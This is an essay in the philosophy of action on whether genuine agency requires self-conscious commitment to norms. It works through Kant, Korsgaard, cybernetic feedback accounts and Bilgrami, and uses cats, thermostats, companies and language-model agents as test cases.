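# Whether agency requires self-conscious commitment to norms, and whether machines can have ends of their own

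## What it means to act, to follow a norm and to have an end

The philosophy of action studies what distinguishes the things a being does from the things that merely happen to it. Some answers draw on Immanuel Kant and appeal to norms. A norm is a standard by which something done can count as correct or mistaken, or as a success or failure, such as the rules of chess or the terms of a promise. Some Kantian philosophers hold that a being acts only if it is conscious of itself as bound by a norm. Other philosophers, drawing on Aristotle, reply that animals act without this consciousness and that human action develops from animal action.

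Seven cases show what the two sides disagree about. A stone falls from a ledge. A thermostat switches on the boiler when the room drops below 20 degrees. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar. A cat chases a mouse. A person who promised to return a book by Friday returns it. A company refunds a customer because its policy offers refunds within thirty days. A language-model agent, which is a large language model running in a loop with tools to carry out tasks over many steps, repairs a faulty program and stops when the tests pass.

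### Events and actions

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. A sleeper's arm may go up because someone tickles her, which is an event but not an action of hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats Wittgenstein's question as the classic one, but it also offers a coarser scale. A fire is active with respect to the log it burns. A cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which the fire does not. People who make phone calls or knit sweaters do so intentionally, and a long tradition regards such actions as exercises of reason. The falling stone belongs with the fire at best, the cat in the middle and the promise-keeper at the top, while the other four are harder to place.

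The safest starting definition is a thin one, on which an action is something a being itself does, rather than something that happens in it or to it. Most twentieth-century theorists required more. On the "standard conception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar has done both things, though she meant only the first. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who established this conception, also tied intentional action closely to acting for a reason. Including these requirements in the definition would prejudge whether bacteria can act, since some theorists attribute a minimal kind of agency to bacteria without supposing that they represent anything.

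Davidson added that an agent's desires and beliefs explain her action by causing it, and he was among the first to see that this kind of causation is not enough to make a movement intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The right desire and belief have caused the right movement, but he has not let go on purpose. One repair requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, so that a climber who was letting go on purpose would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been stickier. Another, from Harry Frankfurt, requires something to guide the movement while it is happening, as well as to start it.

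### Behaviour steered by feedback

An earlier account, which grew out of a weapons project, had described this sort of guidance without mentioning beliefs. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short classification of behaviour that covers both machines and organisms.

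Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the object's distance from the goal controls what the object does next, which engineers call negative feedback. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, restates this as a process in which the effects of the object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing.

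In the thermostat's case, the room is at 17 degrees and the setting is 20. The error of 3 degrees keeps the boiler running until its heat brings the error to zero. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and, unless the cold is too much for it, the room still returns to 20. This is goal-directed behaviour, which means behaviour that adjusts to changed conditions so as to reach the same outcome. The stone's behaviour is not goal-directed, because if someone puts a shelf under the stone, it stops at the shelf.

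Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. Suppose a machine corrects its position in steps, and each step moves it by *k* times the remaining error. An error *e* then becomes (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, the error halves with each step. If *k* is 2.5, the error changes sign and grows by half with each step, so the machine swings wider and wider. Rosenblueth and his colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way, and they compare it with patients who have disease of the cerebellum. Such a patient, asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, makes larger and larger swings as the glass approaches, and spills it. They also suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

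"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further classifies feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, and a bacterium in a sugar gradient seems to do the same. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

The feedback account explains a good deal about how a goal is reached and almost nothing about whose goal it is. The three men's own examples show the difficulty. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition, so its performance is not purposeful. A gun may serve a purpose without having one built into its working. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", but "intrinsically" can only mean here that the steering goes on inside the torpedo. If two wires were reversed, it might steer away from ships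 as reliably as it had steered towards them. The feedback account describes the torpedo equally well before and after the change and gives no ground for calling it mistaken in either case, though the navy that ordered it would have one.

The gap arises because a behaviouristic study, as Rosenblueth and his colleagues define it, examines an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately leaves out its internal organisation. If the chase is the cat's own in a way that warmth is not the thermostat's, and the difference lies in the cat's organisation or history, the method will miss it. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend it by pointing to voluntary human acts, where they take the purpose to be a physiological fact. That may be right about a person lifting a glass, but it does not tell us whether the torpedo has an end of its own, has only an end that someone assigned to it,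 or is merely described as having one because that helps predict where it will go.

### Conforming to a norm and acting in the light of one

Goals usually come with a standard of success. A thermostat that leaves the room at 12 degrees has failed, at least by the householder's standard. A stone that lands on a shelf has not failed at anything, and the law of gravity is not a norm for the stone because the stone cannot break it. Averages are not norms in this sense either. Golob points out in *What Does it Mean to ‘Act in the Light of’ a Norm?* that there is a normal height for humans, for dogs and for Audis, but that nothing about what anyone ought to do follows from it.

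Golob starts from Kant's contrast between things that work in accordance with laws and rational beings, who can act in accordance with their *representation* of laws. A dog trained to get up at the national anthem conforms to a norm, meaning that it behaves as the norm requires, whatever the cause. Its training is enough to explain why it gets up, without any mention of its attitude to the custom. To explain why a person stands, or pointedly stays seated, we have to mention what she takes the custom to demand. If she stands because she takes the norm to require it, she acts in the light of the norm.

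Conforming to a norm and acting in the light of it can each occur without the other. If the borrower forgets her promise but happens to drop the book off on Friday along with some others, she has conformed to the norm without acting in the light of it. If she remembers, sets out to keep her word, and leaves the book at the wrong house, she has acted in the light of the norm but failed to conform. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, draws a similar distinction for thought in *The Activity of Reason* (2009). She holds that to be rational, one has to follow a rational requirement, to "take it as an instruction", and not just have attitudes that happen to satisfy it.

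Taking a norm to require something may well be tacit, so people may act in the light of norms without stopping to think about them. Drivers respond fluently to road signs, and native speakers keep to grammatical rules they could not state. Golob counts these as apparent cases of acting in the light of a norm, and sees them as a challenge to Kantians who make deliberation central.

It is easy to show that the company and the language-model agent conform to a norm, but hard to show anything more. The clerk who issues the refund may take the policy to require it, but that does not settle whether the company does. The agent may write "the task requires all tests to pass" before it fixes the last of them. That sentence is evidence of something, but to say what, an observer would need to know what role it played in what the agent did next, and would also need an account of what it is to take a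 norm to require something.

### Two ways of lacking consciousness

The Kantian claim concerns consciousness of oneself as bound by norms, and "consciousness" has at least two meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting sugar, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Self-consciousness is representing oneself as oneself, for example as the one who believes, wants or is doing something.

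The second is more demanding than it sounds, because people can think about themselves without realizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. Perry knew all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he realized that he was the shopper. The same mistake is possible with promises. Suppose a woman finds a note saying that whoever borrowed Ann's book promised to return it by Friday. If she has forgotten that she is the borrower, she can agree that the borrower is bound by the promise without being aware of herself as bound.

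In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) tells a history of life that shows how one of the two kinds of consciousness might exist in nature without the other. Plants grow deeper roots in dry soil, and single cells recoil from some things and approach others. About 600 million years ago, some organisms began to be aware of their surroundings and to feel hunger, fear, pleasure and pain. Korsgaard allows that there may be no sharp line between perception and what a plant does when it turns its leaves to the sun. Still, a creature that can be hungry or afraid has experiences, and it can have them without thinking of itself as the one who is hungry.

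"Non-conscious system" can therefore mean either a system that has no experiences or one that does not represent itself as itself. A thermostat lacks both experiences and self-consciousness, and presumably a bacterium does too. A cat very probably has experiences but may well lack self-consciousness, which would make it non-conscious only in the second sense. A system could also conceivably keep track of its own commitments, and mark them as its own, without having any experiences. Companies and language-model agents might be systems of this kind. Anyone who argues that a system cannot be committed to a norm because it feels nothing needs a further premise linking commitment to feeling.

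Some phenomenologists, philosophers who start from the description of experience, would dispute the separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* sets out the view that every experience includes a minimal, "prereflective" consciousness of itself, without which there would be nothing it was like to have the experience. On this view, the cat would be self-conscious. But this minimal self-consciousness, present in even the slightest sensation, does not enable the cat to think of itself as bound by anything.

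### The strong thesis and the weaker thesis

Self-conscious commitment, then, is being bound by a norm and aware of oneself as bound by it, so that one can answer for keeping or breaking it. What being bound consists in, beyond a disposition to behave in certain ways, is a separate problem. Two claims about self-conscious commitment are easy to run together:

- The strong thesis: without self-conscious commitment to a norm there is no genuine action at all.
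- The weaker thesis: beings without self-conscious commitment may act, but they do not act in the light of norms.

If the strong thesis is true, the person acts, but the stone, the thermostat, the bacterium and the cat do not. The company and the language-model agent act only if they have self-conscious commitments. On the weaker thesis, the same four cases do not act in the light of norms, and the company and the agent do so only if they have such commitments. Because acting in the light of norms is narrower than acting, the weaker thesis leaves open whether any of these six act. Many people will want to say that the cat does, though nobody will want to say this of the stone.

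Acting in the light of a norm is one way of acting. So if all action requires self-conscious commitment, as the strong thesis holds, then acting in the light of a norm requires it too, which is the restrictive half of the weaker thesis. The converse does not follow. It is consistent to hold that a cat acts when it chases a mouse, and that only self-conscious beings ever do anything because they take a norm to require it. In that case the weaker thesis would be true and the strong thesis false. An argument showing only that cats never act on an "ought" therefore leaves open whether they act at all.

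The stronger conclusion requires a premise about action itself. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent reconstructs such an argument, chiefly from Robert Brandom's work, to reject it. According to the argument, beliefs and desires are the states that explain actions by giving the agent's reasons, and to act for a reason is to be moved by one's acknowledgement of a norm. A being can acknowledge a norm only if it can make the norm explicit to itself, which requires language. So a creature without language has no reasons of its own, and it neither acts nor, strictly speaking, wants anything. The test here is language rather than self-consciousness, but the conclusion about the cat is the same.

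Okrent objects to the second step. A hunting lion that perceives a buffalo upwind of her will crouch in high grass if there is any. If the buffalo is downwind and has not noticed her, she may circle it instead. Her behavior makes sense given her goal and what she perceives, and she can have a reason to crouch without acknowledging that she has one. This seems a better description than one on which she only appears to hunt, and if it is right, the strong thesis is false.

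A Kantian can accept that acting does not require self-conscious commitment to norms. On Korsgaard's account, as Kohler (2021) explains it, animals act, and their instincts play the part that principles of reason play in us. However, Korsgaard (2010) argues in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* that non-rational animals lack "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it.

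The weaker thesis still faces a challenge, though. Okrent also says that animals like the lion, unlike wasps, can respond to their mistakes *as* mistakes, by correcting them. If correcting a mistake this way involves taking some standard to require something other than what the animal did, then the lion acts in light of a norm, and defenders of the weaker thesis must explain what the person who keeps a promise does that the lion does not.

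## Kant and Korsgaard on acting from a principle

On Kant's account, the promise-keeper, unlike the lion, acts on a law she represents to herself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls this capacity to act on principles the will and attributes it only to rational beings. When she returns the book on Friday, she has in mind a law like "people must do what they have promised" and works out from it what to do.

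A maxim, in Kant's terms, is the principle a person acts on. It joins an act to an end, as in "I will exercise in order to be healthy". Two requirements apply to maxims. The hypothetical imperative requires anyone who wills an end to take the means to it, and the categorical imperative requires her to act only on maxims that she can will as universal laws.

Kant's argument that a rational will needs a law starts from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, illustrates this standpoint with an electronic device that controls everything you think today. You decide to work, realise that the device made you decide this, and rebelliously decide to go shopping, but the device must have made you decide that too. Trying to outguess the device will never get you to a decision. To do anything, you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free. So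 a rational will has to regard itself as free of outside causes. But the will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. Since nothing outside the will can supply its law, the will must supply its own.

The step from causes to laws is weak as it stands, because a boiler is also a cause, and it is governed by the laws of thermodynamics without adopting any law. Kant needs a law that the will represents to itself, and Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives a second version of the step that would provide one. On this version, the will is practical reason, so it cannot choose for no reason, and reasons derive from principles. This version depends on that last claim, for which Korsgaard has a separate argument.

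Kant's claim about rational beings is closer to the weaker thesis than to the strong one, because it leaves open whether there is another way of acting.

### Incentive and principle

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) reads Kant as holding that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is a representation of something as attractive or repellent in a particular way, such as edible or dangerous. The principle determines what the agent does about things of that kind. If a cat's principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a mouse's movements are an incentive to chase it. If a person's principle is to help people in need, someone else's need is an incentive to help. The principle also determines what can be an incentive, since a person without that principle might notice the same need and feel no inclination to help.

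The instincts that serve as an animal's principles include what it has learned. After a puppy has met a porcupine and a beehive, it sees both as things to avoid. Korsgaard calls the ability to form such new connections "intelligence" and distinguishes it from rationality.

Korsgaard illustrates the difference between an action and a mere reaction with the smell of a baking pie. The smell can make a man salivate and can make him go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. Both responses are useful, since salivating prepares him to eat the pie, so usefulness does not distinguish actions from reactions. According to Korsgaard, the man grasps going to the kitchen as somehow appropriate. He takes his interest in the pie to be a reason for going, but his salivating does not depend on thinking he has a reason to salivate.

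Korsgaard's account does not quite solve the problem of Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened because a thought unnerved him and not because letting go seemed appropriate to him. The thought that letting go was appropriate could have unnerved him just as badly. The sense of appropriateness has to produce the movement in the right way, and Korsgaard's account still has to explain what that way is.

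The cat's chase must also differ from a reaction such as salivating if it is to be an action. Korsgaard therefore attributes to the cat a "primitively normative response", an automatic sense that the mouse's movement calls for a chase. She has no doubt that action differs from reaction in an animal that does not think about reasons, but she admits that it is difficult to say exactly how. This is the least developed part of her account, and much of the account depends on it.

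### Stepping back from an inclination

On Korsgaard's account, a cat is conscious of a mouse as something to chase, but not conscious *that it wants* to chase it. Human beings are conscious of their wants, which Korsgaard describes as being aware of the ground of their action as a ground. This is a form of self-consciousness because a person must identify herself as the one who has the desire. It does not require her to know her own mind perfectly, which Korsgaard thinks nobody does.

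Someone who is aware of her inclination can ask, "I am inclined to do this for the sake of that, but should I?" In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard describes this as backing up from a desire to get some distance from it: "Now the impulse doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem." The problem is whether the desire is a reason to act, which having the desire does not settle.

Korsgaard gives the example of a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She is tempted to suppress it, but she disapproves of doing so. She believes, following David Hume, that people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm, but this injustice would remain secret and do a lot of good. So she asks whether her disapproval is a reason to hold back. If she decides that it is not,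 she can also ask whether her inclination to do whatever is useful is a reason to act.

Korsgaard holds that this capacity to assess one's own principles makes normative self-government possible and gives people a kind of restraint that other animals lack. A dog's fear of a porcupine may override its curiosity, which is one instinct holding back another, but a person can hold back from an act because she judges it wrong, whichever of her inclinations is strongest. Korsgaard acknowledges that whether any other species has this capacity is an empirical question, though she believes that none does.

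Some philosophers who otherwise share Korsgaard's approach criticize the image of backing up. They ask why a desire should count for anything in deliberation if it is just a push that I find in myself. Some of them hold that a rational being's desires are already expressions of reason, a view that Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, calls "transformativism". Pendlebury instead answers, drawing on Kant, that every finite rational being has its own happiness as an end, and that happiness is the systematic satisfaction of its inclinations. Inclinations therefore bear on what to do, even though they do not originate in reason. The disagreement affects when a person commits herself. If her desire for the pie already includes a view about what she has reason to do, she may not need a further act of endorsement before she goes to the kitchen, whereas she does need some further act if the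 desire comes from outside reason.

### The argument for commitment

Korsgaard's case for connecting human action with commitment is spread over several works. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An action must belong to the agent as a whole, and not to some force at work in her.
2. A creature that is aware of its inclinations must take an inclination as a reason before it acts on it.
3. To take something as a reason is to commit oneself to a general principle.
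4. So a creature that is aware of its inclinations acts only by committing itself to a principle.

A central idea of *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 1999) is that an action must come from the person, and not from a force working in her. Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison between a person and a city, which Garnett (2011) illustrates with Canada in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister the authority to speak for the country. Similarly, if a desire moves someone's limbs without going through her deliberation, something in her has caused a movement, but she has not acted.

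Korsgaard uses "self-constitution" to mean that a person makes herself the single author of what she does by choosing on a principle. On Garnett's reading, the choice unifies a collection of desires and other parts into an agent, so the agent does not have to exist before she makes herself. Garnett also points out that the comparison between a person and a city is only an analogy and cannot prove that people need a constitution to act.

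The claim that a self-aware creature must take its inclination as a reason comes from the account of reflection. Once I notice that I want the pie and could leave it alone, letting the desire determine what I do is itself a choice. Korsgaard uses this point to argue that a person can't be what Harry Frankfurt calls a "wanton", a creature with no view about which of its desires should move it. She thinks that animals are wantons but that people can at most behave like them, because someone who does whatever she feels like doing must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason.

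This is too strong if it applies to everything people do. Korsgaard writes that the reflective mind needs a reason "at least as long as it reflects", and people often act without reflecting. She also accepts that reflection does not have irresistible power. People decide against a second slice of pie, eat it anyway, and feel guilty. Their guilt is evidence that they accepted a principle, but they did not act on that principle. To defend the claim, one has to say that they took their appetite to be a reason of some sort, while judging it to be a bad one. That fits many cases of weakness of will, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that it fits all of them.

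### Willing something for this occasion only

Korsgaard defends the remaining claim, that reasons are general, by arguing that "particularistic willing" is impossible. To will particularistically is to act on a reason for this occasion that is supposed to have no implications for any other.

Suppose a student wants to study tonight and also wants to go out. She has a principle that favours studying, and she decides to study. She regards the decision as her own, not as the result of a conflict between two desires that she merely watched. Korsgaard thinks she can regard it this way only because she regards the principle as expressing herself. If the principle were just a third force that happened to push her towards studying, she would still only be watching.

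Suppose another student has no principle that covers both tonight's desire to study and tomorrow's desire to go out. Nothing about him stands apart from the desires he acts on, so he is identified with one tonight and the other tomorrow. He is, in Korsgaard's phrase, "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", and a heap cannot do anything. Korsgaard argues that he cannot keep himself separate by saying of each incentive, "I am the one who acts on that", because by "that" he can only mean the incentive he is acting on now. The thought is empty, since it says only that he is acting on the incentive he is acting on.

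The argument requires less than the phrase "universal law" suggests. A principle can be what Korsgaard calls "provisionally universal", meaning that the person who wills it is prepared to revise it if an exception turns up. It can also be very shallow. Korsgaard describes a student called Jeremy who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a shop to look at a book, but before he finds it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and the headache keeps him from studying. Jeremy accomplishes nothing all evening, but he does have a universal principle, which is to treat his inclinations as reasons.

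Garnett asks why a person must identify with a principle and not with one of her desires. Suppose the student identifies with a desire about her desires, such as a wish to act on her ambitious ones. She feels that this wish expresses who she is, so she is not a spectator when it prevails. Korsgaard might reply that, on further reflection, the student would see the wish as one more force in her. But the student could also step back from a principle. The lawyer who wonders whether usefulness is a reason can go on to wonder the same about any principle she adopts. Elsewhere, Korsgaard answers that this regress ends with principles that are constitutive of action, meaning principles without which there would be no action. Garnett observes that Korsgaard cannot rely on that answer here, because the argument is supposed to show that there are such principles. In practice, most people stop reflecting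 when they have to act, and they act on a principle or desire from which they have not yet stepped back.

Garnett also asks why a person must identify with something general. Frankfurt describes a mother who has concluded that she ought to give her child up for adoption. When it is time to sign the papers, she "simply cannot bring herself to give her child away", and she identifies with her wish to keep the child. She does not think that other mothers should act on such wishes, or that she should do so with another child. Yet it would be strange to say that she does not act. Korsgaard's point about the empty thought does not help, since the mother can recognise her wish as one of a type without wanting to act on every wish of that type. Similarly, a small child can know that his blanket is a blanket and still refuse another exactly like it.

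The mother seems to me a convincing counterexample to the claim that self-conscious agents must commit themselves to general principles, but less clearly a counterexample to the claim that they must commit themselves to something. She knows what she wants, knows that she thinks the reasons favor the opposite choice, and chooses between them. In doing so she sets herself an end, which gives her a standard of her own. If she then signed the papers by mistake, she would have failed by that standard. Commitment to an end, which need not extend to other people or other days, may be all the commitment a self-conscious agent needs in order to act.

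### What follows for other animals

Korsgaard's argument is about creatures that are aware of their inclinations, whereas the strong thesis covers anything that acts. Getting from her argument to the strong thesis requires the further premise that only creatures aware of their inclinations act. Nothing in the argument supports that premise, and Korsgaard rejects it.

Korsgaard's account also explains how the cat can act without committing itself. She writes that an animal's "desires are its will". The cat does not stand back from its desire to chase, so it needs no commitment to act on that desire. People stand back from their desires when they become aware of them, and then they need a commitment in order to act. Since this need arises from their awareness, it does not show that an animal without such awareness cannot act.

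The cat's action must still belong to the cat as a whole, so Korsgaard has to explain why the cat is not a heap of impulses, like the student who has no principles. The best answer available to her is that the cat's instincts are standing connections, which govern how it responds to whole classes of things. She also follows Aristotle in regarding an animal as matter organised to maintain its own organisation. If this is enough to unify the cat, the unity that action requires can come from an animal's nature as well as from its choices, and the strong thesis is false even by Korsgaard's demanding standard for action.

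The "primitively normative" response makes the weaker thesis harder to defend. Korsgaard adds in a note that an animal acting on instinct is "taking one thing to count in favor of another". If a cat takes a mouse's movement to count in favour of chasing it, the cat is at least close to acting in the light of a norm. Korsgaard distinguishes the cat's action from acting in the light of a norm by saying that the cat's principles are not objects of its attention. The cat takes the mouse to call for a chase without thinking that a principle requires one, and it cannot wonder whether mice are worth chasing.

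The same reply can be made about Okrent's lion, who corrects her mistakes. When she misjudges a pounce and adjusts the next one, she treats the first as a failure to catch the buffalo, but she does not consider whether to hunt buffalo at all. The borrower can notice that she has left the book at the wrong house, and she can also ask whether her promise still binds her if Ann no longer wants the book. It is less obvious that she must be able to ask this to act in the light of her promise. A recruit who follows orders exactly and never thinks to question them surely acts in the light of his orders. Korsgaard would say that he could question them even if he never does. The weaker thesis then depends on how much an unused capacity can contribute to what someone is doing now.

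### Whether anyone could act badly

If people act only by committing themselves to principles, an account of action must allow them to commit themselves to bad ones. Critics doubt that Korsgaard's account does, because she holds that the categorical imperative is constitutive of action. If nothing that violates it is an action, then a murder that violates it is not an action, so nobody has acted wrongly.

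Korsgaard answers by comparing actions with houses. A house has to provide shelter, and one with a leaking roof does this badly but is still a house. It becomes a mere pile of bricks only when it provides no shelter at all. Similarly, a bad action is a defective one, which does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. Garnett thinks this fits badly with the argument against particularistic willing, which appears to allow no degrees, since a person either has some principle of choice or is a heap. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, adds that people who pursue evil ends often plan carefully and may be thoroughly unified.

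A better reply uses a distinction that Korsgaard drew in 1992. In her usage, the categorical imperative requires only acting on some law, while the moral law requires acting on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable cooperative system. An egoist who always serves his own interests satisfies the categorical imperative but violates the moral law. More recently, Korsgaard has written that all rational actions, good or bad, follow a law that the agent chooses or at least allows to determine what he does.

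This allows the murderer to count as an agent, but Pauer-Studer sees a problem. Korsgaard derives morality from autonomy, and if an autonomous will is necessarily a moral one, it cannot autonomously choose an evil law. Pauer-Studer therefore proposes that the categorical imperative is constitutive of *moral* agency but not of agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn the wrong way is still playing chess, while someone who rejects the rules altogether has stopped playing. Likewise, someone who rejects morality altogether may lose his identity as a moral agent but remains an agent.

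The objection therefore damages the attempt to derive morality from agency far more than the link between human action and commitment, because the murderer has still committed himself to something. Jeremy has too, but his case shows how little the commitment may amount to. He does what he feels like doing, as does a creature with no principles, and an observer who followed either of them for an evening might see no difference. Korsgaard would have to answer that Jeremy can ask himself whether wanting a beer is a good enough reason to go to the bar.

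### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without aiming to constitute himself as an agent, Enoch imagines someone who does not care about being one. This person is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a non-agent who is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim, and he performs "shmactions" instead of actions. Enoch asks why the standards of agency should matter to such a person, since the rules of chess matter only to someone who has a reason to play. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that a chess player should leave a building that is about to collapse, even if advancing the rook is the correct move.

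Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, playing chess, like every other such activity, is already an exercise of agency. Second, nobody can leave agency and then consider whether to return, as a player can with chess, because considering this is something that agents do. A shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already exercising agency.

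Silverstein objects that agency is easy to escape, since people do it every time they fall asleep. Leaving agency deliberately requires acting, but that does not make it inescapable, just as having to do something in an office in order to leave it does not make the office inescapable. Silverstein instead defends Korsgaard by arguing that Enoch's question is ambiguous. The question makes sense when an agent asks it, perhaps while deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic, and the standards of agency then determine the answer. It makes no sense coming from a non-agent, because only a being that can act for reasons can have reasons.

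Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that agency brings certain commitments with it, and questions only their authority. Commitment may therefore still be a condition of agency even if his objection succeeds. If the replies to him succeed, they show only that anyone who asks for reasons is subject to the standards of agency, and a cat does not ask for reasons.

Silverstein does, however, suggest that a shmagent who really lacked what makes agents agents would resemble Frankfurt's wanton or a squirrel. On the view Silverstein defends, squirrels do many things, but none of them for a reason. "Agent" here means a being that acts for reasons, so a squirrel that isn't an agent may still act in the thin sense of doing something itself. Silverstein acknowledges that some philosophers think acting for a reason requires only a suitable desire and belief, and that they might count squirrels as agents.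 Neither Enoch's question nor the replies to it can show whether these philosophers are right.

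## What a commitment is, beyond a disposition to behave

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. A commitment must be more than that if Jeremy, the student in Korsgaard's example, committed himself to a principle and a creature with no principles could have behaved just as he did.

### Failing to live up to a commitment

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, draws the distinction by pointing to an ambiguity in the word "desire". A desire to smoke a cigarette can be an urge or a commitment, something the person thinks she ought to do. If she has both, she has two desires. Beliefs have the same two sides. Someone who believes there is a table in front of her is committed to believing that she will be hurt if she runs into it, whether or not the thought has occurred to her.

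A failure to behave as expected casts more doubt on a disposition, such as an urge, than on a commitment. If a lump of sugar stayed whole in hot tea, we would doubt that it was soluble. But someone committed to keeping her promises can break one, or even break them often, and still be committed. Her commitment requires her to accept criticism when she fails and to try to do better, perhaps by cultivating a disposition she lacks. She can be committed even if she hasn't noticed the failure yet. Bilgrami describes a man who sincerely says that his health is fine but behaves as if he were anxious about it. He is still committed to what he says if he would accept criticism once he noticed how he was behaving.

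Being disposed to acquire a disposition does not amount to a commitment either. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that a person may be disposed to become disposed to scroll through social media compulsively without thinking that she ought to scroll. Likewise, a potential addict is disposed to become disposed to use a drug, but is not thereby committed to using it.

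A person can be strongly disposed to do something without being committed to it. An addict may expect, correctly, to go on using heroin, but if he gets through a day without the drug, he has not let himself down and has nothing to put right. A person can also have a commitment that her behaviour fails to meet. Suppose the borrower forgets to return Ann's book by Friday. She is ashamed, thinks Ann's complaint is fair, brings the book round, and writes the next due date on her calendar. An addict who is trying to give up also fails to meet a commitment each time he relapses.

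Shame alone is weak evidence of commitment. The borrower might be ashamed only because Ann found out, or she might be ashamed every time and change nothing, which is why Bilgrami also asks whether she tries to do better. Good behaviour can mislead too. A borrower might return every book on time only so that others will think he is committed, like the hypocrite Taylor and Gaita discuss in *Integrity*.

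### Is this only a more complicated disposition?

Being prepared to accept criticism looks like a disposition too. Bilgrami allows in a footnote that second-order dispositions may help characterise commitments, but denies that commitments reduce to them. The argument adapts G. E. Moore's "open question". Someone who knows all her dispositions can still ask whether she ought to act on them, and unlike the question of whether a bachelor is unmarried, this has no trivial answer. So "commitment" does not mean the same as "disposition".

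Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Bilgrami replies that anyone who can consistently deny that a commitment is a disposition must be thinking of the commitment in some other way. If that way is naturalistic, Moore's question comes up again, and if it is not, the reduction has failed. Thomas Baldwin, a commentator in the symposium on Bilgrami's book, answers that we can think of a natural property in non-naturalistic terms.

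Baldwin's answer seems right, so a commitment may turn out to be a very complicated disposition. It would still differ from the addict's disposition, because it would include responding to one's own failures *as* failures, and it would be hard to describe without mentioning norms. A thermostat responds to an error of 3 degrees by running the boiler, but it does not accept criticism. To explain what accepting criticism adds, we have to say that the person believes she has fallen short of what she ought to have done. Bilgrami's account therefore helps us tell commitments from mere tendencies, but it does not explain commitment in terms of something simpler.

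### Knowing what one is committed to

Bilgrami infers that people must know their own commitments, since nobody can try to live up to a commitment she does not know she has. Calvin Normore, another commentator, disagrees. He has commitments to family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but does not acknowledge. Still others follow logically from his other commitments, whether or not he realises it.

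Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate being bound by a norm from being committed to it in Bilgrami's sense. If the borrower loses all memory of her promise, she is still bound by it, but she cannot try to keep it. Bilgrami accepts that people may not have thought of the commitments that follow from their other commitments, so they only have to know the original one.

Baldwin raises a different difficulty. "I intend to go to New York but I'm not going to" is incoherent, whereas "I want another cigarette but I'm not going to have one" is ordinary. An intention commits a person to doing something, but a desire seems to do so only if she endorses it. This fits Bilgrami's distinction if we count the unendorsed desire as an urge.

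Self-knowledge also matters to what we may hold people responsible for. Bilgrami starts from P. F. Strawson's view that our practice of holding people responsible rests on attitudes such as resentment, and adds that resentment is justified only if the person knows the state of mind behind her action. Krista Lawlor objected in a review that when a self-deceived person harms someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well as for her ignorance of it. Bilgrami grants that we do, but argues that we are not justified in doing so. This demanding standard would excuse many people who don't know their own motives, even when those motives are obvious to their friends.

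### From hunger to holding oneself to account

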